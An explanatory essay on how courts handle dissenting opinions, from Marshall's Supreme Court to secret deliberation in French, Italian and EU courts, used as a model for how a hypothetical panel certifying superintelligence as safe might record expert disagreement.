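# Judicial dissent as a model for expert disagreement in rulings on AI safety

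## Dissenting opinions and the idea of certifying superintelligence as safe

A dissenting opinion, or dissent, is a written opinion in which an outvoted judge explains why the case should have been decided differently. Courts in the United States, Britain and India publish dissents under the judge's name, while courts in France and Italy do not allow them. Any expert panel making a yes-or-no ruling on a dangerous technology would face the same choice, and the stakes would be highest for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. If governments one day appoint a panel to rule on whether anyone can build such a system safely, and the panel splits, the question would be whether the minority should publish its reasons or the panel should issue one text and keep the disagreement private.

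No government has appointed a panel to certify that superintelligence can be developed safely. The idea follows from a public call in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Somebody would have to establish that they agree. If an appointed panel did so by a vote, its formal finding would be a certification, and the panel would be a certifying panel. Courts are a useful comparison because judges have argued for more than two centuries about publishing dissents, under rules that differ between countries, and there is evidence of the effects of publishing them. It is harder to determine how closely a court resembles a panel of AI experts.

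### How a court of several judges decides

Judicial dissent arises in courts where several judges hear a case together, mostly appeal and constitutional courts. These courts usually have an odd number of judges so that a full bench cannot tie.

The parties first file written arguments. In many courts their lawyers then appear at a hearing, where the judges question them, and afterwards the judges meet alone. At the US Supreme Court only the nine justices attend this meeting, and they speak in order of seniority, starting with the chief justice. They take a provisional vote, and one judge on the winning side drafts an opinion and sends it to the others, who may ask for changes as a condition of signing. Some switch sides at this stage, so a draft that began as a dissent occasionally becomes the ruling. The court publishes once every judge has signed or written an opinion. In many civil-law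 systems (the codified legal systems of continental Europe and of the countries that borrowed from them), one judge, the rapporteur, studies the file and drafts a proposal before the others deliberate.

An invented case illustrates the types of judicial opinion. A statute makes innkeepers pay for luggage that guests lose "inside the inn". A thief takes a suitcase from the courtyard, and the guest sues. Three of the court's five judges hold that a walled courtyard is part of the inn, so the guest wins. Their text is the majority opinion, which gives the reasons of the judges whose votes decide the ruling. A fourth judge also finds for the guest, but only because the porter had already taken the suitcase from her hand. She writes a concurring opinion, which accepts the result for different reasons. The fifth judge would rule against the guest because the courtyard is open to the street all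 day, so he writes a dissent. Lawyers call any individual opinion attached to a ruling, whether concurring or dissenting, a separate opinion.

The ruling becomes a precedent, an earlier ruling that later courts must follow or give a reason for not following. When another guest loses a bag in another courtyard, she wins without a new argument about courtyards. When a third loses one from a car park across the road, the innkeeper's lawyer will argue that a car park is different, and the court may agree. Twenty years later, the court, with new judges, may decide that the fifth judge was right and declare that its courtyard ruling is no longer law. This is called overruling, and it makes the fifth judge's opinion a vindicated dissent.

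Judges can also agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. If two judges had relied on the courtyard and two on the porter, the guest would still have won by four votes to one, but no set of reasons would have had a majority. Most experts could likewise vote "safe" for incompatible reasons.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its single operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, listed the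 AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the early signatories, alongside Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. It also reported the institute's own US poll, in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The institute did not specify who would decide whether the first condition had been met, or how they should record disagreement among themselves. The word "broad" suggests that the drafters expected some scientists to dissent. But 5% dissent and 30% dissent could both be compatible with "broad" agreement, and the percentage depends on whether the count includes all scientists, all AI researchers, or only the much smaller number who work on controlling advanced systems. A survey could measure the spread of opinion, but judging whether the minority had found a flaw that the majority had missed would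 require a written account of their reasons.

The conditional part of the sentence drew the sharpest objection. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement and disagrees with Ball, records the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another signatory, replied that he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that reformers demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor rules are far easier to implement.

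Tegmark's analogy works better for starting a ban than for ending one, because a ban that ends on a finding needs someone to make that finding. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, a panel would be voting on both how large the risk is and how much risk is tolerable. Two members could agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand and still vote differently.

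### How the ban would end

The most detailed attempt to turn the Statement into policy is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and subject runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to inspection.

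Nearly all of the paper concerns how to stop, with little more than a paragraph on how to start again. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until conditions are "no longer catastrophically dangerous", but leave the exact details open. They suggest that lifting it might require a strong field of research in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems. It might also require an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. As before, one condition is a consensus that nobody has the job of establishing.

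The full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a draft treaty with more institutions and procedures. The treaty has no end date. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, so either country can block a change. Other member states may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them. The Council convenes a review conference every three years. A Technical Body tests AI models and advises on the limits. The Council appoints the body's Director-General and can recall that person.

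In this scheme, individuals or agencies make the judgments about safety. The Director-General may exempt activities that he or she deems safe, subject to either country's veto. The Technical Body may pause a training run until it judges that the run can safely continue. Inspectors from both countries must give written approval for each run in the monitored range, and either side may refuse. The articles on governance, technical review, revision and duration do not provide for a panel of experts to vote on whether the ban should end. The draft uses the word "certification" for a finding that dangerous work has stopped.

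Under these rules, a disagreement about ending the ban leaves it in force. That is a defensible default, and it suits people who regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. But disagreement can work against caution elsewhere in the draft. The Director-General's urgent changes to the limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and either country can block the inspection of a suspected site. The Council must also explain any amendment it proposes, but a member that blocks one need not explain why. Scientists elsewhere would learn that Washington or Beijing had objected, but might never learn whether the objection was technical.

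### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public body appears to have legal power to certify that superintelligence, or even today's most advanced general models, can be built safely. The nearest equivalent in the United States is informal. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Yet by October 13, Conner (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, with rules the administration had not published, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If that description is accurate, American developers already need a kind of permission, and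 the public sees neither the reasons for granting it nor any objections. The French and Italian courts also keep their votes secret, but they publish their rulings.

The government's own testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money.

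Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarizes a September proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to give third-party evaluators permanent access to AI laboratories to verify their safety measures. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its contents as internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 and that their board committees will aim to meet by January 31, 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators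 took part in their risk assessments, but it does not create a license. Some evaluators also publish written reviews of laboratories' own risk reports. These measures concern whether a company keeps its promises or how one model behaves, and none amounts to a ruling on whether superintelligence should go ahead.

The accord's title can mislead because "super intelligence" has several definitions. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, points out that Trump's executive order of the same day defines it as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" covers. Under that definition, an American document declaring super intelligence safe could refer to an ordinary AI system such as a spam filter. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for a threshold that no system has yet crossed, and the draft treaty defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out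 the destruction of humanity. A certifying panel would have to choose a definition before it voted.

Congress has bills that would go further, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. Most of its measures would wait 18 months.
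- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the administration already does.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. MeriTalk reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, whereas under the draft treaty a deadlock over lifting the ban keeps it in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities. These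 proposals all deal with particular models or companies, and a government department normally announces its decision as a single text in its own name. The sponsors could still specify whether a dissenting examiner may publish.

### Three ways to handle a split bench

Courts handle dissent in roughly three ways. In common-law countries, where past rulings are a main source of law, courts show how each judge voted and let any judge publish a signed dissent. Most international courts, including the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, issue a judgment in the court's name and let judges attach separate opinions. Some civil-law courts, including the French and Italian, keep deliberations secret, barring judges from revealing the debate or the votes, and issue a single ruling in the court's name with no individual opinions.

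Part of the dispute is about a court's authority. Supporters of a single ruling argue that when a 5–4 split is visible, the losing side learns that it nearly won and is encouraged to resist. Defenders of dissent reply that people already know judges disagree, and that a majority writes a more convincing opinion when it has to answer its best critic in print. Researchers can test both claims because they concern how readers react.

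Secret votes can protect a judge's independence, because the government that appointed her cannot punish her for a vote it does not know about. Signed votes remove that protection, but they also reveal when a judge always sides with the government that appointed him.

A published dissent can help courts correct a mistake later by giving future judges a worked-out argument for overruling. Many dissents have no such effect, though, and a judge who dissents out of habit tells readers little about the case at hand. Courts that publish no dissents also overrule their own decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether any judge saw the mistake at the time.

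## The case for signed, published dissents: common-law courts

English courts long had no joint opinion for a judge to dissent from. In the Court of King's Bench, which dates from the 12th century, each judge gave his own opinion aloud in turn. Lawyers call these seriatim opinions. People worked out what the court had decided by counting the judges on each side, then finding the reasoning with the most support among the majority. England had no official law reports until the 18th century, so lawyers relied on other people's notes from court. In *The Value of Dissent*, Bumatay (2024) mentions an account in which law students took these notes.

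Lord Mansfield, who became chief justice of that court in 1756, wanted to make the law more predictable for merchants. He had the judges confer in private, agree on a result and the reasons for it, and issue these as a unanimous, unsigned "opinion of the court". Over several decades, American judges combined the two English methods into the form that most common-law lawyers now recognize, a single majority opinion with signed dissents beside it.

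### Marshall's opinion of the court

The law that set up the US federal courts in 1789 did not specify how the Supreme Court should deliver its rulings. At first the justices mostly gave their opinions seriatim. Thomas Jefferson approved, because separate opinions showed that each judge had understood the case and how much support each precedent had. He also feared a strong federal judiciary, and the confusion separate opinions caused helped keep it weak. Oliver Ellsworth, chief justice from 1796, preferred Mansfield's method because he wanted a strong federal government. Under him, the Court issued more than 70% of its decisions in its own name, though many of these were in simple cases.

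John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, made it normal for the US Supreme Court to issue a single opinion. Hoeffner (1991), in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, counts 26 cases with written opinions between 1801 and 1804. Marshall wrote for the Court in 24 of them and recused himself from the other two, and nobody dissented. William Johnson, whom Jefferson appointed in 1804, assumed that he would give his own opinion whenever he disagreed. He later told Jefferson that after he did so he "heard nothing but lectures on the indecency of judges cutting at each other". He gave in for a while, but eventually wrote about half of the dissents of Marshall's time.

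Close to 93% of the Marshall Court's thousand or more decisions were unanimous, but letters from the period suggest that this was partly because justices held back dissents. Justice Joseph Story withheld one even though, he wrote, "I was never more entirely satisfied that any decision was wrong", because a colleague had persuaded him that habitual dissent weakened the Court. According to Johnson, Marshall sometimes wrote the Court's opinion against his own vote. The justices also shared a boardinghouse for two months a year and had to hear many routine property and contract disputes, on which it is easier to agree.

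Marshall's successor, Roger Taney, did not try as hard to keep the Court together, and the share of divided decisions roughly doubled to about 15%. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that black Americans could never be citizens, the justices wrote six concurrences and two dissents besides Taney's opinion. Justice Benjamin Curtis sent his dissent to the Boston press for publication on the day of the ruling, which Bumatay thinks may be the first time a judge used a dissent to address the public. Curtis resigned six months later, amid hostility on the Court.

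Dissent became routine only in the 20th century. Justices dissented in 7% of Supreme Court cases between 1801 and 1940, and in 52% between 1941 and 1997. The first figure seems low beside the 15% for Taney's court, and the two counts may measure different things, but the jump is too large for a difference in counting to explain. Part of the increase came from the justices' power, from 1925, to choose most of their cases, which left them with fewer easy appeals. They also became less willing to join opinions they disagreed with, an earlier habit that a book review on the history site Bunk describes with the scholar Robert Post's phrase "norm of acquiescence." By the 2006–07 term, the justices issued a single opinion with no separate writing in only a quarter of their cases.

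### Common-law courts that hold dissents back

Not all common-law courts have allowed published dissents. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Britain's colonies, voted by majority but issued a single text because it was formally advising the monarch, who could not act on contradictory advice. An Order in Council first allowed its members to publish dissents in 1966. An 1845 Pennsylvania statute forbade publishing dissents in the state's official law reports. Hoeffner thinks most dissents achieve nothing, but he still considers this ban worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

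Ireland's exception has the clearest logic. The Irish President may send a bill to the Supreme Court before signing it. Under Article 26 of the constitution, one judge then announces the majority's decision, and the Court may not disclose even that another opinion exists. If the Court upholds the bill, no court may ever question the validity of the resulting law. A dissent therefore could not persuade a later court to strike the law down, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing it. Legislators considering repeal might still want to read it.

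Other courts choose to issue a single opinion in some cases. McCormick (2016), in *'By the Court'*, studies the Supreme Court of Canada's practice of issuing some constitutional rulings unanimously and without a named author. In the United States, all nine justices joined one opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held school segregation unconstitutional. Hoeffner cites a memorandum, dated the day of the ruling, in which Justice William O. Douglas wrote that four of the justices had voted against their own view.

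Defenders of dissent rarely object to such cases, because each justice remained free to refuse. Unanimity on a court that allows dissent shows that no justice felt strongly enough to dissent, which readers cannot infer from a single text issued by a court that forbids it. But unanimity does not prove agreement, since Douglas's memorandum and Story's letter both show judges signing what they did not believe.

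### Before publication

The judges a dissent criticizes are the first to read it. After the majority's author circulates a draft, the dissenter circulates a reply. The author can then answer the criticism in her opinion or drop the claim that provoked it, which usually narrows the ruling. If she does neither and the reply is good, a colleague in the majority may change sides.

In *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, Ginsburg (2007) describes each of these outcomes from her own time on the US Supreme Court. She wrote for the Court when it held that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not exclude women. She considered the published opinion "ever so much better than my first draft" because of Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent. In another case, she drafted a dissent for herself and one other justice and ended up writing for the Court, with only two colleagues dissenting. She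 also describes Louis Brandeis, a justice from 1916 to 1939 whose unpublished opinions fill a book. He would withhold a finished dissent if the majority softened its text, and sometimes without any concession if he thought the ruling would do little harm.

Ginsburg guessed that a dissent gained enough votes to become the US Supreme Court's majority opinion no more than four times a term. Vitale (2014), in *The Value of Dissent in Constitutional Adjudication*, reports higher figures from two other researchers. Peter McCormick found that an initial minority at the Supreme Court of Canada became the majority about 255 times between 1984 and 2011, in roughly a quarter of divided panels. Saul Brenner's 1980 study of the US Supreme Court found that justices changed their votes in 61% of cases, and that in 14% of those cases the change turned a minority into a majority.

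Those counts show that judges change their minds after the first vote, but not that a draft dissent caused the change. A judge may switch because of a conversation, a second look at the record, or the majority's draft, which can be weaker on paper than it sounded in the meeting. Timing also seems to matter. Grimm, in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe*, recalls that at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, where he was a judge, a dissenter waits until the end of long deliberations to announce the plan to write, and the majority then rarely reopens the discussion. An American dissenter, by contrast, circulates a text while colleagues are still deciding whether to sign.

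None of this strictly requires publication. A judge on a court with secret votes can send colleagues a critical memorandum. Hoeffner even argues that the best dissent is one that persuades the majority and so never appears, and that a draft does a court little harm while it stays private. But a judge who cannot publish has less to bargain with. Brandeis could get changes because the majority knew what he would otherwise publish. Schermers and Waelbroeck (2001), in *Judicial Protection in the European Union*, concede the point, although they oppose dissents at the European Union's court. Where judges cannot publish dissents, they write, the court may omit from its judgment any argument on which its members failed to agree.

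### What the defenders claim

The claim judges make most often from experience is that dissent improves the majority's reasons. Judge Learned Hand, who disliked dissents, nevertheless named the vice they discourage, which is to "win the game by sweeping all the chessmen off the table". An author who expects a public reply has to address the inconvenient facts and arguments. Justice Brennan, who served from 1956 to 1990, adds in his lecture *In Defense of Dissents* (1986) that a dissenter can do "damage control" by marking the limits of a ruling that goes further than it needs to. Lawyers in later cases can then use the dissent to argue that the ruling does not cover their clients.

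Hoeffner points out that when dissenters try to limit the damage by reading a ruling narrowly, the more convincing they are, the less reason a higher court has to overturn it. Dissenters may also be tempted to make the ruling sound worse than it is. A frequently dissenting judge warns in *Dissenting* that this can increase the harm, presumably because later courts may accept the dissenter's broad reading. The evidence that dissent improves courts' reasons is almost all testimony from judges, including several who were fond of dissenting.

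Jefferson argued that judges should take personal responsibility for their opinions. He wanted each judge to "throw himself in every case on God and his country", so that people could excuse his errors and value his honesty. Brennan considered dissent a duty as well as a right, at least where the disagreement is significant and deeply held. He argued that a judge who thinks the Court has departed from the Constitution owes it to the community to expose the departure. Scalia, who served from 1986 to 2016, gave a more private reason in his 1994 lecture *The Dissenting Opinion*. In a passage that Vitale quotes, he describes writing for oneself alone, without having to accommodate colleagues, as "an unparalleled pleasure".

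All three rest on the idea that a judge should answer only for her own reasoning. Schermers and Waelbroeck write that this makes it harder for a junior judge to hide behind stronger personalities, and that it keeps outsiders from blaming a judge for a decision she opposed. The argument is good only if judges can dissent openly without being punished for it. US federal judges hold office for life, so a president who dislikes a dissent cannot retaliate by declining to reappoint its author.

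A published dissent also shows the losing side how close the case was and whether any judge accepted its argument. As Hoeffner notes, a dissent shows the losing lawyer that the whole bench considered the case, and that the others did not simply sign what one judge had written. Justice Bushrod Washington gave a similar reason in 1805, in the first dissent of Marshall's time. He felt he owed it to himself and to the people who had spent money and time on the case to show that he had not formed his opinion "hastily or inconsiderately". But Hoeffner also quotes a critic from 1905 who objected that dissents draw attention to who happens to sit on a court. A litigant who loses 5–4 may conclude that he lost because of one appointment.

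The most famous argument for published dissents is that they address future readers rather than the parties. Charles Evans Hughes, who later became chief justice, thought that a judge who dissents in a final court is addressing "the intelligence of a future day", when a later decision "may possibly" correct the error. Scalia thought that such dissents also protect a court's reputation. When a ruling turns out to be a terrible mistake, he wrote, it is comforting to find that some of the justices saw the danger at the time. Ginsburg, who disagreed with him about which rulings were mistakes, quotes him with approval.

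Hughes was writing about later judges, but a dissenter can also appeal to a legislature. In 2007 the Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a Goodyear tire plant, had complained too late about years of unequal pay. Ginsburg read a summary of her dissent aloud from the bench and wrote that the ball was in Congress's court. Members responded within days, and Congress eventually changed the law. The wait was much shorter than Hughes had in mind. Congress could correct the ruling because the Court had interpreted a statute, which legislators can rewrite.

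The benefit Hughes claims for dissent is also the least certain. Vitale, who defends dissent in Canada, accepts that dissents rarely persuade a future court. The case for publishing them then depends on how valuable the few persuasive ones are, and on whether a later court would have reached the same result without them.

### Dissents that open an appeal

A dissent normally has no legal effect, but some systems give it one. Under Canada's Criminal Code, when a provincial court of appeal upholds a conviction, the convicted person usually needs the Supreme Court's permission to appeal further. If one of the appeal judges dissented on a question of law, the person may appeal on that question as of right, without permission. Prosecutors have the same right when they lose over such a dissent. A dissent based only on believing a different witness does not create this right. The court of appeal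 must specify the dissent's legal grounds in its judgment, so the Supreme Court knows exactly what it has to decide.

New Jersey has a similar but broader rule that also covers civil cases. The state's constitution gives the losing party a right of appeal to the state Supreme Court when an Appellate Division judge dissents, and the court rules limit the appeal to the issues on which the judges split. In North Carolina, a statute guaranteed a hearing in the state's highest court after a dissent in the Court of Appeals, until the legislature repealed it in the 2023 budget act.

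With an automatic appeal, people who might prefer not to revisit a ruling cannot prevent its review. On a panel of three, one judge with a legal objection is enough to trigger the appeal. The drawback is that the top court must spend time on cases it would not have picked, some of which may matter only to the parties. A judge might also dissent mainly to secure a second hearing, or withhold a dissent to spare the parties another year of litigation. A panel on superintelligence could borrow the Canadian version. A member's dissent on a specified kind of question, such as whether a safety test measured what the majority thought it measured, would send the ruling to a second body whether or not the majority wanted a review.

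In the US federal courts, dissents influence further review without controlling it. A panel of three judges normally hears a federal appeal, and the full court can rehear it. Hoeffner found that of sixteen cases that the full Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had decided since 1980, only three came from unanimous panels. Ginsburg thought that an impressive dissent in a lower court could alert the Supreme Court to a hard question. Hoeffner's figures show only a correlation, because judges dissent more in difficult cases, which would attract further review anyway.

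### The charge of self-indulgence

Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom lawyers call the Great Dissenter, wrote in a dissent that dissents are generally "useless" and "undesirable". Many critics suspect that judges know the arguments against dissenting and do it anyway because they enjoy it, and some judges have admitted as much. *Dissenting* describes its author's enjoyment of the practice and, a few lines later, calls it in one sense a "useless exercise", since nothing he writes changes the law. Scalia, too, described dissenting as an "unparalleled pleasure". Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought that Douglas sometimes seemed disappointed when colleagues agreed with him, because he lost the chance to write a stinging dissent.

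Dissents also take time to write and answer, and other litigants wait while the judges argue. On the Second Circuit in the 1940s and 1950s, Jerome Frank dissented from Charles Clark's opinions more than from anyone else's, and Clark came to see him as an enemy. Their colleague Learned Hand begged Clark to stop shouting and "for God's sake file the opinions".

A judge can enjoy writing a dissent and still be right, and readers can judge the argument without knowing the motive. This is a better defense of dissent than the usual one, that most judges find it a chore, though Flanders does say in *The Utility of Separate Judicial Opinions in Appellate Courts of Last Resort* that appellate judges by and large dislike it. Motive matters more to how often judges dissent, because a judge who enjoys it may come to do it out of habit. Bumatay, who had written more than 50 dissents in a few years on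 the federal bench, asks himself whether he is shaping the law or adding to the country's divisions. He concludes that respectful dissent is worth having.

Brandeis thought that in most matters it is more important that the law "be settled than that it be settled right", and he saved his dissents for the rest. Ginsburg tried to follow his example. Before 2007 she had read a dissent aloud only six times in thirteen terms, so people noticed when she read two in one term. Brennan also thought that dissent for its own sake had no value.

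Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* argues against this restraint. It describes a new federal appeals judge, a friend of the author, who was surprised to find that his colleagues suppressed written dissents in all but important cases. The article objects that nobody can reliably tell which cases are important, since a small exception to a legal doctrine can grow until it threatens the doctrine itself. This objection is strong where a problem starts small. Restraint also has a drawback that Brandeis's admirers tend to overlook. If judges routinely withhold their disagreement, a unanimous ruling is no longer evidence that they agreed. But a court that published every objection would make the important ones hard to notice. Brandeis's rule makes more sense for tax law, where Congress can amend an unclear provision, than for rulings that are hard to undo.

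Tone is a separate problem. Entrikin (2017), in *Disrespectful Dissent*, blames Scalia for a legacy of incivility. Scalia held that sharp dissents need not cause bitterness, and cited his friendship with Brennan, from whom he dissented as regularly and as sharply as from anyone. Ginsburg mentions her friendship with Scalia in the same spirit. Two friendships do little to outweigh the feud between Frank and Clark, or Curtis's resignation. Hoeffner thinks that each dissent does little damage but that the damage builds up as dissents become more frequent, which seems about right.

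Ginsburg did not think signed dissents would suit every court. American and British judges usually reach the bench in middle age, after a career in practice or teaching. In much of continental Europe, judges join the profession soon after university, and their promotions generally depend on the recommendation of older judges. A young judge who published a dissent there could be criticizing the people who would decide her next job.

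## The case for one ruling and secret votes: civil-law courts

Secret voting removes the danger that Ginsburg described. Under the rule of secret deliberation, a judge in Paris or Rome who loses a vote may not tell anyone outside the room that she opposed the ruling. The court's single ruling does not show how she voted either, so her superiors cannot hold her vote against her.

Courts can deliberate in private and still publish dissents, as the US Supreme Court does. Raffaelli (2012) explains in *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, written for the European Parliament, that many legal systems keep the discussion secret but let an outvoted judge publish her reasons. Stricter courts also keep each judge's vote secret.

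### What the courts hide, and from whom

Raffaelli traces the custom to monarchy. Judges declared the will of the king, and because a king can have only one will, their judgments had to look unanimous. Religion influenced the wording. When she wrote, judges in strictly secular France still swore to keep their deliberations secret "religiously". The French codes for civil and administrative cases also state that deliberations are secret, and in some countries breaching that secrecy is a crime.

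Italian courts keep secret how many judges agreed with a ruling, as well as which ones. The Constitutional Court has fifteen judges, and eleven are enough to decide a case. A majority of those voting decides, and the vote of the court's president breaks a tie. In *Presentazione del libro di Nicolò Zanon*, a talk from October 2025, Mazzarolli points out that six judges can therefore strike down an act of parliament if eleven attend, and that the president decides if twelve attend and divide evenly. Nobody can appeal, and readers cannot distinguish either result from a 15–0 vote.

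Belgium's Constitutional Court has six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges, so a published vote could show the two language groups on opposite sides of a constitutional question. In Austria, the public sees only the outcome of the Constitutional Court's vote. The Constitutional Court Act requires a definite majority and, as Kelemen (2013) notes in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, sets out in detail what the judges must do when no view has one.

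The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rules on EU law for all 27 member states, and its statute provides that its deliberations "shall be and shall remain secret". The governments appoint its judges, one from each state, for renewable six-year terms. Because votes are secret, a government cannot tell from the ruling whether its judge voted for its position. Raffaelli calls the CJEU the notable exception among international courts.

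### The argument for a single ruling

A classic statement of the case comes from an 1875 commission of the German Reichstag, which was working on a law to organize the courts and refused to let outvoted judges publish their dissents. According to its report, which Kelemen quotes, a court's main function is to decide the case justly and uphold the authority of the laws, "not to provoke scientific discussions over legal questions". The commission thought the law would develop better through "careful reflection in libraries" than through polemical dissents. On this view, a litigant needs to know what the law requires of him, and one judge's private opinion has no bearing on that. The weakness of this argument is that scholars would not know which objections had troubled the judges.

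Defenders also think that a court persuades more people when it issues a single ruling without dissents. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, accepts in its *Report on Separate Opinions of Constitutional Courts* (2018) that a ruling with a dissent attached may look less credible than a unanimous or seemingly unanimous one, particularly after a close vote. A single ruling also gives the losing side no minority text to quote. That matters most to a court like the CJEU, which answers questions from national judges and relies on them to apply the answers. Raffaelli reports the fear that dissents would weaken the CJEU's authority over these judges. A national judge who disliked an answer could quote a dissent by the CJEU judge from her own country.

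The argument for a single ruling is stronger when a court is new. Kelemen reports that the legal scholar Hjalte Rasmussen, who wants the CJEU to publish dissents, accepts that the ban served a legitimate purpose in the Court's early years, when it had to establish the standing of a new body of law. Germany's Constitutional Court worked for 19 years before parliament allowed dissents, and Lithuania's for 15. A panel that ruled on superintelligence would also be new, and some governments would probably look for a reason to ignore it.

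Critics of dissent can point to Spain's first constitutional court, which the Second Republic founded under the constitution of 1931 and whose judges could publish dissents. Camoni (2021), in *Due importanti lezioni europee per l'introduzione dell'opinione dissenziente nella Corte costituzionale italiana*, reports that several scholars count those dissents among the main causes of the court's bad reputation, because judges used them to carry on political disputes. One scholar complained of right-wing and left-wing judgments. Others reply that the court was a victim of the period's bitter politics. The drafters of Spain's 1978 constitution knew this history and still allowed dissents. In 1979 legislators removed a Senate amendment that would have made them anonymous.

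Secret votes protect judges from governments much as a secret ballot protects voters, and a judge who wanted to sell his vote could not prove how he had voted. Raffaelli finds the argument particularly strong where the executive appoints or reappoints judges, and adds that even a judge serving a single term may be thinking about her next job. Secrecy also makes it harder for journalists to sort judges into political camps.

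Mazzarolli draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. He argues that public dissent would make it harder for a timid judge to hide or to carry out politicians' orders. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on who controls the judge's career. Kateřina Šimáčková, then a Czech constitutional judge, discusses the problem at the CJEU in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*. She argues that a ban on dissents may weaken each judge's sense of responsibility for the ruling, but recognizes that in some EU countries disloyalty to the state could now put a judge's career at risk. She thinks the best protection would be a long, non-renewable term.

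The remaining argument for secret votes is that they make compromise easier. A judge who has announced a position in public, or is about to, may feel that giving way looks like defeat. If her vote is secret, she can drop an objection in return for a narrower ruling without readers knowing that she changed her mind. Brandeis got concessions from his colleagues because he could publish a dissent. A judge who votes in secret can't use that threat, but she also has no readers expecting her to stand firm. Schermers and Waelbroeck concede that such compromises may leave gaps in the reasoning.

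### An American proposal for unsigned rulings

Suzanna Sherry, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants the US Supreme Court to adopt much of the continental model. In *Our Kardashian Court (and How to Fix It)* (2020), she argues that the justices have become celebrities who play to their fans. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, she proposes that Congress require the Court to issue unsigned opinions with no concurrences, dissents or vote counts. The reviewer returned to the article after a draft of *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion ruling, was leaked, and thought her plan more achievable than adding justices to the Court.

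Since life tenure already protects US justices from the president who chose them, Sherry's concern is the audience a justice may want to please. Her evidence for the problem is easier to accept than her remedy. A 2016 study by Richard Hasen, cited by SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, found that justices made eight times as many public appearances between 2005 and 2014 as in the 1970s. SCOTUSblog also mentions Justice Sonia Sotomayor's best-selling memoir and her guest appearance on *Sesame Street*. Sherry's remedy, a statute about opinions, would not affect books or television. She could answer that justices first attract followers through their signed opinions, which seems true of Scalia and Ginsburg.

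Sherry's statute would also leave later justices without concurrences and dissents to draw on. Feldman, in *Empirical SCOTUS*, looked at the majority opinions of three recent terms and found that they often relied on separate opinions from earlier cases, and on concurrences more than dissents.

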